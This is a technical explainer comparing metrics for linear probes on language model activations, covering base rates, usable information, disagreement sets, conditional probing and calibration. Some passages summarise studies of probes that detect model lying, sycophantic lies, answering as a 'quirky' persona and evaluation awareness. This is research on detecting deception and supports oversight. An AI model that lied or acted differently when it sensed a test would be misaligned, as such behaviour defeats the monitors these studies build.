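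For example, suppose we record only whether an activation is on the high or low side of a threshold. Of 10,000 texts, 200 mention a court case, and 180 of those are on the high side. So are 65 of the other 9,800. The label has an entropy of 0.141 bits, which falls to 0.041 once we know the side. The side has an entropy of 0.166 bits, which falls to 0.066 once we know the label. The reduction is 0.100 bits either way. Now suppose half the texts are in the past tense, and 80% of those and 20% of the rest are on the high side of another threshold. The same calculation gives 0.278 bits. The past-tense label therefore gives more information about which side of its threshold an activation is on, even though the label is much harder to predict.

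Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, and they estimated it with this lower bound. A probe only has to model the probability of a label, whereas estimating mutual information directly would mean modelling how activations are distributed over hundreds of dimensions. *Bird's Eye* (2021), another paper on information-theoretic probing, describes this as a well-known difficult problem.

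Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, since it gives the tightest bound. This contradicted the usual preference for simple probes.

Xu and colleagues took a different view in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which is the source of the term. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. They therefore defined information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out the definition, it is

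I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log-loss that any predictor in V can achieve from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic-regression probes, it measures what a linear probe can extract. The colour of a disc in Othello-GPT, for example, is usable by a non-linear probe but hardly by a linear one.

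The same idea has a third source in data compression. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Voita and Titov derived log-loss and some variants of it as training objectives from *minimum description length*, the principle that the best account of data is the one that gives the shortest encoding. Here, the data are the labels, which are sent to a receiver that already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or parameters to predict the labels makes the full message longer.

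*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information, which restricts the predictors, is directional, so what a linear probe extracts about the label from the activation generally differs from what a linear model extracts about the activation from the label. But a linear probe's output depends only on its score s = w·h + b, so its usable information is also a lower bound on the mutual information I(Y; s). Because I(Y; s) is symmetric, it also measures how much the label reduces uncertainty about the activation's position along the probe's direction.

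### A case where the metrics disagree

We can use the normal-class model to show how much these measures can differ. In this model, the class means are d standard deviations apart and the AUC is Φ(d/√2). Suppose a common concept has a base rate of 50% and an AUC of 0.90, which requires d = 1.81, while a rare concept has a base rate of 2% and an AUC of 0.99, which requires d = 3.29.

The first alternative to AUC is the share of the score's variance that the label accounts for. In units of that standard deviation, the variance within each class is 1, and the difference between the class means adds π(1 − π)d², so the share is

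variance explained = π(1 − π)d² / (1 + π(1 − π)d²)

For the common concept, π(1 − π)d² is 0.25 × 3.285 = 0.821, so the label explains 0.821/1.821 = 45% of the variance in the score. For the rare concept, the same quantity is 0.0196 × 10.82 = 0.212, and the label explains 17.5%. The rare concept changes the score a lot, but it applies to only one text in fifty, so most of the variance is among texts without it. The rare label would explain 45% only if the class means were 6.5 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.99999.

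We can rank the two concepts by mutual information without calculating it exactly. For the common concept, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 81.8% of texts correctly. Knowing only which side of this threshold a score falls on leaves 0.685 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the score itself provides at least 0.31 bits. The rare concept can provide at most its label entropy, 0.141 bits, even with a perfect probe. Numerical integration gives 0.424 bits for the common concept and 0.104 for the rare one.

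The table compares the two concepts on nine measures, assuming that both probes output the true probabilities. Accuracy skill is the share of the constant guess's errors that the probe avoids.

| Measure | Common concept (50%) | Rare concept (2%) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.99 | Rare |
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 99.1% | Rare |
| Brier score | 0.128 | 0.0068 | Rare |
| Log-loss | 0.399 | 0.026 | Rare |
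| Accuracy skill | 64% | 56% | Common |
| Brier skill | 49% | 65% | Rare |
| Share of label entropy | 42% | 73% | Rare |
| Usable information | 0.424 bits | 0.104 bits | Common |
| Variance explained | 45% | 17.5% | Common |

All the raw scores favour the rare concept, but log-loss, Brier score and accuracy would do so even if its probe were a constant guess. The skill scores remove that advantage but still disagree. Each is 0 for a constant guess and 1 for a perfect probe, but the values in between are not equivalent across metrics or base rates.

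Brier skill is the share of the label's variance that the probe accounts for, while variance explained is the share of the score's variance that the label accounts for. For the rare concept, Brier skill is 65% and variance explained is 17.5%. Brier skill suits a researcher who wants to know how well the activations predict the concept, and variance explained suits one who wants to know how well the concept predicts the activations.

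### Bits or share?

Dividing usable information by the label entropy, H(Y), gives the share of label entropy, which is also the skill score for log-loss. In the example with high and low sides, 0.28 bits of usable information out of 1 bit of label entropy is a share of 28%, while 0.10 out of 0.141 bits is 71%.

The share measures how nearly the activation determines whether the concept applies. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether the model has encoded court cases at all, since a rare concept shouldn't rank lower merely because there was little uncertainty to remove. The number of bits measures how much the label tells us about the activation, on average over texts. This is closer to what a researcher wants if they may keep only one concept as a description of the activations, because a rare concept's label tells us little about a typical activation, even when the activation almost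 determines the label.

Pimentel and colleagues' results show the same reversal in real data. They trained non-linear probes on activations from multilingual BERT to predict either a word's part of speech or its dependency label, which gives its grammatical relation to the word it depends on. The table shows the information extracted, calculated from their label entropies and held-out log-losses.

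| Language | Parts of speech | Share | Dependency labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.38 bits | 94% | 4.03 bits | 90% |
| Turkish | 2.67 bits | 88% | 2.83 bits | 72% |
| Korean | 2.71 bits | 89% | 3.77 bits | 90% |

In all eleven languages tested, the probes recovered more bits of information about dependency labels than about parts of speech. Dependency labels have more classes and a higher entropy, so there is more to predict. As a share of entropy, the probes recovered more about parts of speech in every language except Korean. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the dependency probe also received the activation of the second word.

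An average in bits can also hide a large effect on a few texts. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes *pointwise* usable information, which compares the probe's log-loss on a single example with that of the constant guess. In the normal-class case, the rare concept's probe gains 4.4 bits on the average positive text and only 0.016 on the average negative one. Weighting these by 2% and 98% gives the 0.104 bits in the table. The common concept's probe gains an average of 0.42 bits in each class, so the rare concept's probe is about ten times as informative on the few texts where its concept applies. A researcher trying to explain why certain activations are unusual may care more about the gain on those texts than about the overall average.

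### When the experimenter sets the base rate

Usable information and variance explained depend on the base rate in the test set, which the researcher often chooses. Suppose the researcher collects equal numbers of texts with and without court cases instead of taking texts as they come. If the scores within each class are distributed as before, AUC stays at 0.99, but the rare concept's usable information rises from 0.104 to 0.82 bits, and the variance it explains rises from 17.5% to 73%. The rare concept now has nearly twice as many bits as the common one, which reverses their ranking, although the model and the probe's direction are unchanged.

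AUC helps here because it does not depend on base rates. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on corrupted copies, made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. This procedure produced a near-equal split between the two classes. The split does not measure how often a model encounters ungrammatical sentences, so a figure in bits would partly reflect the design of the dataset.

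They then tested the probes on sets of human judgments in several languages. They chose AUC for sets of single sentences because the share of acceptable sentences wasn't always 50% and because the rival score, the language model's own probability for the sentence, has no natural threshold. The probe on Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.83 on the Swedish set, against 0.66 for sentence probability, and 0.65 on the Russian set, against 0.47. Base rates alone can't explain the probe's lower AUC on the Russian set. AUC also depends on which ungrammatical sentences a set contains, and the Russian ones may be harder to detect.

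If the researcher knows how common the concept is in the texts that need explaining, a balanced test set can still give a useful figure in bits. The researcher first corrects the probe's constant for the natural base rate, then averages the log-loss separately over positives and negatives, and weights the two averages by that base rate. For court cases, the averages after correction are 0.857 for positives and 0.0091 for negatives, so the log-loss at a base rate of 2% is 0.02 × 0.857 + 0.98 × 0.0091 = 0.026. Subtracting this from 0.098 and converting to bits gives 0.104 bits again. This works only if the balanced set's positives and negatives resemble the natural ones.

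The constant guess must also use the same base rate. If a researcher trained on balanced data and used 0.5 as the constant guess on texts with a base rate of 2%, the guess would have a log-loss of 1 bit per text. A probe that always output 0.02, whatever the activations, would have a log-loss of 0.141 bits per text and would therefore appear to extract 0.86 bits of information per text.

### Objections to measuring information

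Pimentel and colleagues raised a serious objection to their own proposal. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain with real-valued vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations, so they contain exactly as much information as the sentence. By this measure, we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

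The mutual information between each concept and the full activation may be known before any experiment. If the text shows whether it is in the past tense and whether it mentions a court case, then both labels can be fully recovered from the activations of any model that preserves its input, so the mutual information equals the label entropy. The common concept would score 1 bit and the rare one 0.141 bits, even in an untrained model. Ranking concepts by bits is informative about the model only when the probe is restricted, for example to a single direction. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that simple probes may show how easily a later part of the model could extract information, and called for a rigorous definition of *ease of extraction*.

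A lower bound may also be loose by different amounts for different probes. Pimentel and colleagues tested both BERT and fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as these vectors do. But on Turkish the BERT probe had a higher log-loss, 0.36 bits compared with 0.23 for the fastText probe. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the limited training data.

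The probe for a rare concept will usually be further from the best possible probe, because it has fewer positive examples to learn from. A training set of 1,000 texts has about 500 examples of a concept present in 50% of texts, but only about 20 of one present in 2%. This matters little for the comparison if the common concept's usable information exceeds the rare concept's label entropy, because no probe can extract more information about a concept than its label entropy. But if the common probe extracts only 0.08 bits and the rare one 0.05, a larger training set might reverse the order.

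*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures the information that a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples, so the measure can be plotted as the data grow. With unlimited data, it approaches mutual information if the learner's set of models includes the true one, and Xu and colleagues' version if it doesn't.

Unlike mutual information, this measure can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent but a learner believes they match two-thirds of the time. After seeing one coin, the learner predicts the other with an average log-loss of 1.085 bits. Giving each side a probability of one half would have a log-loss of 1 bit, so the information is −0.085 bits. Similarly, Pimentel and Cotterell found that with very little data, their probes on high-dimensional activations such as BERT's predicted worse than a simple guess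 from label frequencies. A negative figure for a rare concept may therefore mean that the probe overfitted a few positives, even if the activations contain the concept.

Probes on random representations sometimes do as well as probes on trained ones. To address this, *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) proposes comparing representations by *model evidence*, the probability that a representation and a type of probe give to all the labels, averaged over the probe's possible weights before training. By the chain rule of probability, minus the logarithm of the evidence is the total log-loss when the probe predicts each label after learning only from the earlier ones. This measure therefore penalises probes that need many examples, much as description length does. Over 28 tasks, a random representation never beat a trained one on it.

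Evidence is meant for comparing representations on one task. When used to compare probes for different concepts, it has the same problem as raw log-loss, because a rare concept's labels are easy to predict even without the activations. The researcher would still need to subtract it from the score of a constant guess under the same procedure.

### Predicting activations from concepts

Predicting activations from the concepts is a more direct way to explain them. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) call this an *encoding probe*, as opposed to the usual *decoding probe*, and note that neuroscientists already predict brain activity this way.

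In wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech, linear decoding probes identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the phone, or speech sound, with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The gap alone doesn't show that speaker identity influences the activations more, because the two tasks have different numbers of classes and different constant-guess baselines.

The encoding probe works as follows:

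1. For each sampled moment of speech, collect features such as acoustic measurements, phone probabilities, the speaker's identity, grammatical labels and a word vector.
2. Fit a ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict the activation from all the features together.
3. On held-out data, calculate the unexplained variance, which is the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the total sum of squares.
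4. Remove one group of features, refit the model and measure how much the unexplained variance rises.

For example, if the full model leaves 60% of the variance unexplained and the model without phone features leaves 68%, phone features explain 8 percentage points that the other features can't. Every group's contribution is then a share of the same total, the variance of the activations.

Shen and colleagues used about 230,000 moments of recorded audiobooks for the speech models and about 180,000 tokens for BERT. In the original wav2vec2 and in a version fine-tuned for speech recognition, acoustic features and phone features each contributed more than speaker identity at every layer. The decoding scores had given the opposite impression. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the explained variance in the upper layers, and removing phone or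 acoustic features made almost no difference. Decoding probes still recovered phones from those layers with accuracy well above that of a constant guess.

In BERT and the two tested versions of wav2vec2, word vectors contributed more than grammatical features, but removing either group raised the unexplained variance. The models therefore encode some grammatical information that the word vectors don't capture.

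A group of features can explain more variance just because it has more dimensions. In Shen and colleagues' study, the word vectors had 100 dimensions and the acoustic features had 25. When the word vectors were compressed to 25 dimensions, they kept only about 57% of their contribution in wav2vec2, and at 10 dimensions they kept about 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore regard comparisons of the same features across models as more robust than rankings of different features within one model.

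Two yes-or-no concepts avoid this problem because each is a single number. The base rate still matters, though. Given one such concept, the encoding probe predicts the mean activation of each class, and a rare class adds little variance. Both concepts would also explain very little of the total variance. If an activation had 768 independent entries and the two concepts from the normal-class case each affected one of them, the common concept would explain about 0.11% of the total and the rare one about 0.03%.

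Explained variance also depends on the units of the activations. If the sum of squares pools all the entries, multiplying one entry by ten multiplies its contribution by a hundred. A concept that affects a high-variance entry may therefore appear more important than one that affects the others, although rescaling doesn't change either concept's mutual information with the activation.

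## What if the rival concepts mostly share the same labels?

The labels for rival concepts often match on nearly every text, as they do for "this is true" and "most people believe this". A probe can then score well for a concept the model doesn't represent.

Suppose two concepts, A and B, each apply to half of 1,000 test texts. Their labels match on 900 texts. Of the other 100, 50 have only A and 50 have only B. The activations encode A perfectly along one direction and contain no other information about B, so a probe trained for B will read A's direction. Its calibrated output is 0.9 when A applies and 0.1 when it doesn't.

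| B's probe, scored on B's labels | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 texts | 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| The 900 where A and B match | 100% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| The 100 where they differ | 0% | 0.00 | 0.81 | 2.303 |

All four metrics look good on the full test set, although the model doesn't represent B. The probe is wrong on all 100 disputed texts. It gives 0.9 to those with only A and 0.1 to those with only B, so it ranks every A-only text above every B-only text, and the AUC on these texts is 0.

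A's probe would score perfectly here, so a researcher who tested both concepts would choose A. One who tested only B might conclude that the model represents B. Errors in A's labels could mislead even a researcher who tested both. If 12% of A's labels were wrong at random and all of B's were correct, A's probe would have an accuracy of 88% and a log-loss of 0.367, and B's probe would score better.

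### Scoring the texts where the labels differ

The *disagreement set* contains the test examples that the two concepts label differently. With yes-or-no concepts, the labels there are complements: whenever A's label is 1, B's is 0. Every pair that a probe orders correctly for A is therefore in the wrong order for B, so

AUC for B = 1 − AUC for A

A single number shows which concept the probe follows. It is 1 if the probe follows A completely, 0 if it follows B completely, and about 0.5 if it follows neither more than the other.

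Log-loss also depends on how confident the probe is. Suppose the probe outputs p for a text that has only A. Its log-loss is −ln p under A's label and −ln(1 − p) under B's, so the gap in A's favour is

−ln(1 − p) − (−ln p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

This is the log-odds of p, which for a logistic-regression probe is the score w·h + b. For a text that has only B, the gap is the same with the sign reversed. Where the labels match, the gap is zero. The difference in log-loss over the whole test set is therefore the average signed log-odds on the disagreement set, multiplied by the fraction of test texts in that set. In the example, this is 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.22.

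The corresponding gap in the Brier score is 2p − 1, which can't exceed 1, but the log-odds have no limit, so a few confident outputs can reverse the log-loss result. Suppose five disputed texts contain only A and five contain only B. The probe gives A's label a probability of 0.7 on four texts of each kind and 0.001 on the fifth.

| Metric on the ten disputed texts | A's labels | B's labels | Better |
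|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.36 | A |
| Accuracy | 80% | 20% | A |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.392 | A |
| Log-loss | 1.667 | 0.963 | B |

If the disagreement set has equal numbers of each kind, changing the probe's constant b doesn't affect the log-loss gap, because the change adds as much to the gap on one half of the set as it subtracts on the other. Doubling the weights and the constant doubles the gap, so scale affects its size but not which concept it favours.

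Disagreement sets are often small. For a probe that favours neither concept, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.06 with 50 texts of each kind and about 0.13 with ten. Researchers can write or collect more disputed texts, since the AUC doesn't depend on how common such texts are.

Labelling errors are also concentrated in these sets. If 2% of A's labels were wrong in the example, the set would keep 98 of the real disagreements and gain 18 texts on which the concepts actually agree. Errors would make up 16% of the set, and A's AUC would fall from 1 to 0.84. With 12% of the labels wrong, B would score better than A, as it did on the full test set. The labels of disputed texts are therefore worth checking by hand.

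Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used disagreement sets to test whether a model's activations contain private information about whether it will answer a question correctly. They trained one probe on the model's own activations and others on different models' activations for the same questions, all to predict whether the first model would be right. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected only another model's success could do well.

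On all the questions in TriviaQA, a factual quiz dataset, Gemma's own probe beat the best rival by 0.018 in AUC, averaged over layers. The advantage was zero for Llama and −0.010 for Qwen. On the questions where the models' results differed, the advantage was 0.034 for Gemma, 0.018 for Llama and 0.015 for Qwen, all statistically significant. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

These advantages are small, and the absolute AUCs are low. Ashuach and colleagues also report each advantage as a share of the distance to a perfect AUC, which implies AUCs of roughly 0.53, 0.50 and 0.57 for the models' own probes. Because the labels are complements, an AUC of 0.50 means that Llama's own probe predicted Llama's success no better than it predicted the other model's.

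They trained their probes on all the questions and used the disagreement set only for testing. A probe trained only on disputed examples could read the rival label and reverse it. In the opening example, such a probe would have an AUC of 1 for B on the disputed texts and 0 on the other 900. It is better to train on equal numbers of texts with both concepts, neither concept, only A and only B. A's label then gives no information about B's, so if the activations encode only A, the AUC for B will be about 0.5.

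### The Alice-and-Bob study

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, made early use of disagreement-set AUC to test whether a probe for truth would keep tracking the truth when a model's answers were false. They finetuned language models to judge sums as Alice or Bob would, depending on which name was in the prompt. Alice is always right, but Bob thinks the first digit of every sum should be one higher, so he accepts 3 + 29 = 42 and rejects 3 + 29 = 32.

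The dataset contained no sums that both characters accepted. A quarter of the sums were true for Alice alone, a quarter were true for Bob alone, and both rejected the other half. The base models were six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each was finetuned with three prompt formats, making 24 models.

The main test had two steps:

1. Train a linear probe on activations from prompts that name Alice, using Alice's labels.
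2. Apply it to prompts that name Bob, and calculate AUC on the sums where Alice and Bob disagree, counting Alice's label as correct.

"This sum is correct" and "the model will say that this sum is correct" have the same labels whenever the prompt names Alice, so the two concepts could not be told apart using the training data. Their labels differ when the prompt names Bob. On those prompts, an AUC of 1 means that the probe tracks Alice's correct labels, and an AUC of 0 means that it tracks Bob's, which are also the labels the model learned to output.

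The probes mostly still matched Alice's answers, even though the models' outputs matched Bob's. Probes from middle layers matched the correct answer, but those from later layers often matched the model's output. A probe could do well on Alice's prompts either way, so you couldn't tell from its score there which of the two it had learned.

In a harder test, Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's easy sums and applied them to Bob's hard ones, this time scoring all the examples. Difference-of-means directions averaged an AUC of 0.81 against the correct labels, and logistic regression averaged 0.74. The models' own outputs reached 0.89 on hard sums when the prompt named Alice. The difference-of-means figure fell to 0.74 with a varied mixture of prompt formats. About 1% of random directions in the final layer reached 0.80 once the researchers had used Alice's easy sums to choose each direction's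 sign, so a high AUC on this dataset required little supervision.

They also used probe outputs to detect when a model was answering as Bob. Detectors fitted only on Alice's easy sums distinguished Bob's hard prompts from Alice's with an average AUC of at least 0.98. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested such detectors on more tasks. AUC was usually very high for arithmetic but mixed on other tasks, and it was lower on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable Mistral 7B.

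The follow-up also checked whether finetuning had worked, by comparing each model's log-loss on Alice's labels with its log-loss on Bob's. This is the same gap as before, computed from the model's answers instead of a probe's outputs. A gap of zero or less meant that the model had not learned to favour the right character. When detectors did badly on Llama, the gap was generally small, so some of the failures may reflect weak finetuning. On a sentiment task, though, detection was poor even with a large gap.

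### Conditional probing

An AUC of 0 on the disagreement set shows that a probe follows A, but the activations may still contain separate information about B. Suppose that in the opening example a second direction carries a weak cue that matches B's label 80% of the time, whatever A's label is. The best probe for B adds the evidence from both directions, with A contributing log-odds of ±2.20 and the cue ±1.39. The cue can never outweigh A, so the probe still predicts A's label on all 100 disputed texts, and its AUC for B there is still 0.

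Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a method that can detect such a cue. It measures how much an activation h adds to a baseline that the researcher already has. With A's label Y_A as the baseline and B's label Y_B as the target, it works as follows:

1. Train a probe to predict B's label from A's label alone.
2. Train another to predict B's label from A's label and the activation together.
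3. Subtract the held-out log-loss of the combined probe from that of the probe with A's label alone.

The difference estimates the usable information about B in the activation, beyond what A's label already gives:

I_V(h → Y_B | Y_A) = H_V(Y_B | Y_A) − H_V(Y_B | Y_A, h)

Here is the effect of adding the cue:

| Information used to predict B | Accuracy | AUC | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's label | 90% | 0.900 | 0.325 |
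| Cue alone | 80% | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| A's label and cue | 90% | 0.954 | 0.252 |

The cue lowers the log-loss by 0.073 nats (0.105 bits) per text but doesn't change accuracy. Without the cue, the drop in log-loss would be zero, because the activations would add no information about B beyond A's label. If the activations encoded B perfectly, the drop would be 0.469 bits.

Subtracting the scores of separate probes would be misleading. The cue might seem worthless because, on its own, it predicts B 0.253 bits worse than A's label does. Conditional probing doesn't penalise the cue for lacking information that A's label already supplies.

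The researcher can then swap the concepts and measure how much the activation adds about A once B's label is known. Here it adds 0.469 bits, because the activations encode A perfectly. In the other direction, if the cue exists, the activation adds 0.105 bits about B once A's label is known. Without the cue, it adds 0. When both concepts have the same base rate, the maximum possible gain is the same in both directions, so neither has an advantage from its label entropy.

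The cue's contribution to AUC can't be measured as directly as its contribution to log-loss. Log-loss is an average over texts, so the cue's contribution can be measured separately among texts with A and texts without it, then averaged. AUC is an average over pairs, and many pairs combine a text with A and a text without it. In the example, A's label alone puts 81% of the pairs in the right order for B and 1% in the wrong order, and leaves 18% tied. Among the tied pairs, the cue raises AUC from 0.5 to 0.8, which adds 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.054 to the overall AUC. The same cue would add a different amount if A left a different share of pairs tied.

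Researchers report gains in AUC. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) combined a probe with a simpler predictor, the entropy of the model's first output token, to distinguish one type of wrong answer from others. The combination changed the AUC by 0.12 for LLaMA, −0.07 for Qwen and 0.17 for Gemma, though the fall for Qwen was within sampling error. Such changes show whether the probe improves the ranking, but they don't measure how much information it adds.

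Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to find which layers of language models contain part-of-speech information that the word itself doesn't reveal. In ELMo, an early language model, the ordinary comparison with a word-vector baseline gave 0.20 bits for the middle layer and 0.16 for the top layer. Conditioning on the word vectors raised these to 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent loss between layers. In RoBERTa, the ordinary comparison suggested that part-of-speech information faded in later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the input faded. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same trends.

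A positive result can still mislead when A is a matter of degree. If the model represents how strongly A applies, and B is more common among strong cases, the activation will help predict B beyond a yes-or-no label for A, even if the model doesn't represent B separately. A finer label for A, such as a rating from 1 to 5, would reduce this problem.

### Similarity between probe directions

Another way to compare the two probes is to measure how similar their directions are, usually with *cosine similarity*. This is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It gives every dimension equal weight, including those along which the activations hardly vary.

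*Mahalanobis cosine similarity* corrects for this. For weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and a matrix Σ holding the variances and covariances of the test activations, it is

(w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √[(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)]

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the same texts, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The measure is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

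Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 900 and 1, and the weights are (0.1, 1) for one probe and (0.1, −1) for the other. The correlation between the probes' scores is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, because the entry on which they agree accounts for most of the variation in their scores. The ordinary cosine similarity between their weights is −0.98, which wrongly suggests that the probes are nearly opposite.

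In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that this measure predicts how well a probe transfers to another dataset. They trained truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B using several kinds of true and false statements and several kinds of lying. For each pair of datasets, they trained a probe on one, measured its AUC on the other, and compared that AUC with the probe's similarity to a probe trained on the second dataset. Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUC (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

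One dataset reversed the usual labels. Its prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. As on a disagreement set, a value well below 0.5 means the probe's scores track something relevant but rank the statements in the opposite order.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explained why AUC and similarity are closely related. They assume a base rate of 50% and the normal-class model, in which a separation of d between the classes gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2). If the probe trained on the test dataset separates the classes almost perfectly, its score is nearly equivalent to the label, so the similarity approaches the correlation between the transferred probe's score and the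 label, which is d/√(4 + d²). AUC and similarity both level off as d grows, and plotting AUC against similarity gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of about 1/√π = 0.564 in the middle.

| d | Similarity | AUC | 0.5 + 0.564 × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.447 | 0.240 | 0.248 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

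The relationship held across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, with R² always above 0.93, compared with as low as 0.06 for ordinary cosine similarity. It weakens when the comparison probe is a difference-of-means direction (R² = 0.79) or when Σ describes only the variation within each class (0.83). It also weakens if the tasks have different base rates or poorly separated classes. The method explains transfer but still needs labels for the test dataset.

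Two probes can have high similarity even when they detect different concepts. Two balanced sets of labels that match on 90% of texts have a correlation of 0.8. If a model encoded A and B perfectly along separate directions, their probes would therefore have a similarity of about 0.8 on the full test set and −1 on the disagreement set. In the opening example, where B's probe reads A's direction, the similarity is 1 on both sets.

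Low similarity doesn't rule out a shared direction either. Ying and colleagues trained truth probes on single datasets, and most did barely better than chance (AUCs of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the separate probes had missed a direction that worked across the datasets.

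### Do the probes rank the same examples alike?

Two probes can have similar AUCs and still disagree about which examples most clearly show the concept. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, with probes that distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information. They trained separate probes on a Twitter dataset and a Reddit dataset, using activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one dataset had AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, which might suggest that both had found the same feature.

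They then ranked the same texts with the transferred probe and with a probe trained on the target dataset. The rank correlation was moderate, and for trained classifiers it often fell to around 0.5 or lower in deeper layers. They also compared the top fifth of each ranking, dividing the number of texts in both by the number in either. This overlap was often below 0.2, which means the two top fifths shared less than a third of their texts. Two random rankings would give about 0.11. The bottom fifths overlapped more, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so the rankings matched better on which questions were not rhetorical.

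The top-ranked Reddit texts show how the probes differed. The Reddit direction favoured long passages that used questions to build an argument, while the Twitter direction favoured short, abrupt questions. The text that the Twitter direction ranked first came 230th under the Reddit direction, and human annotators had labelled the text it ranked second a real request for information.

A low rank correlation between two probes is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two noisy probes for the same concept won't agree perfectly. In the normal-class model, two probes with AUCs of 0.80 and independent errors would correlate at only 0.26 on a balanced test set. A correlation of 0.5 therefore suggests that the probes share more than their ability to predict the label. Training two probes for the same concept on separate halves of one dataset would show how much disagreement comes from limited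 training data.

Probes can also disagree about texts that both concepts label the same way. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate true statements from everything else in sixteen models. They then retrained each probe on the same activations after relabeling some statements that were neither true nor false as true. When the relabeled statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", the change flipped up to 40% of the probe's judgments about ordinary true statements. With statements from well-known fiction, it flipped at most 8.2%. A disagreement set would not reveal these flips, because both definitions label ordinary true statements as true.

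A probe can separate two groups of texts without tracking a related property within those groups. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, for example, the directions that separated test prompts from ordinary use had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with judges' scores for how much the models voiced awareness of being tested. Their mutual information with those scores was below 0.04 nats (0.06 bits).

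## Should a probe lose because its probabilities are badly calibrated?

Suppose a calibrated probe outputs 0.75 for half of the activations and 0.25 for the other half. Multiplying its weights and constant by three triples its log-odds, from ±1.10 to ±3.30, and changes the outputs to 0.964 and 0.036. The probe's direction stays the same, and every activation stays on the same side of the 0.5 threshold. But on the quarter of activations that the probe gets wrong, it now gives the correct label a probability of only 0.036. The table compares both versions with a weaker rival and a constant output.

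| Probe | AUC | Accuracy | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.75 or 0.25) | 0.75 | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| Log-odds tripled (0.964 or 0.036) | 0.75 | 75% | 0.233 | 0.860 |
| Weaker calibrated rival (0.6 or 0.4) | 0.60 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The tripled probe has a worse log-loss than a coin flip, and a clearly worse one than a rival that is right only 60% of the time, but its Brier score is better than either's. Larger multipliers would raise its log-loss without limit, while its Brier score would level off at 0.25.

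The original probe extracts 0.19 bits of usable information per example, and the tripled one extracts −0.24 bits. Both use the same direction in the same activations, so the difference can't come from what the activations contain. This is the main argument against letting a probe lose for bad calibration. The length of the weight vector is irrelevant to whether the activations encode a concept, and dividing the tripled probe's log-odds by three would restore the original outputs exactly.

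### How a good direction gets bad probabilities

The most common cause of bad calibration is training data that a linear probe can separate perfectly. If some direction puts every positive training example above every negative one, making the weights larger along that direction moves each output closer to its label. The training log-loss therefore keeps falling and has no minimum, so the weights grow without limit unless the software stops or a penalty on large weights holds them back.

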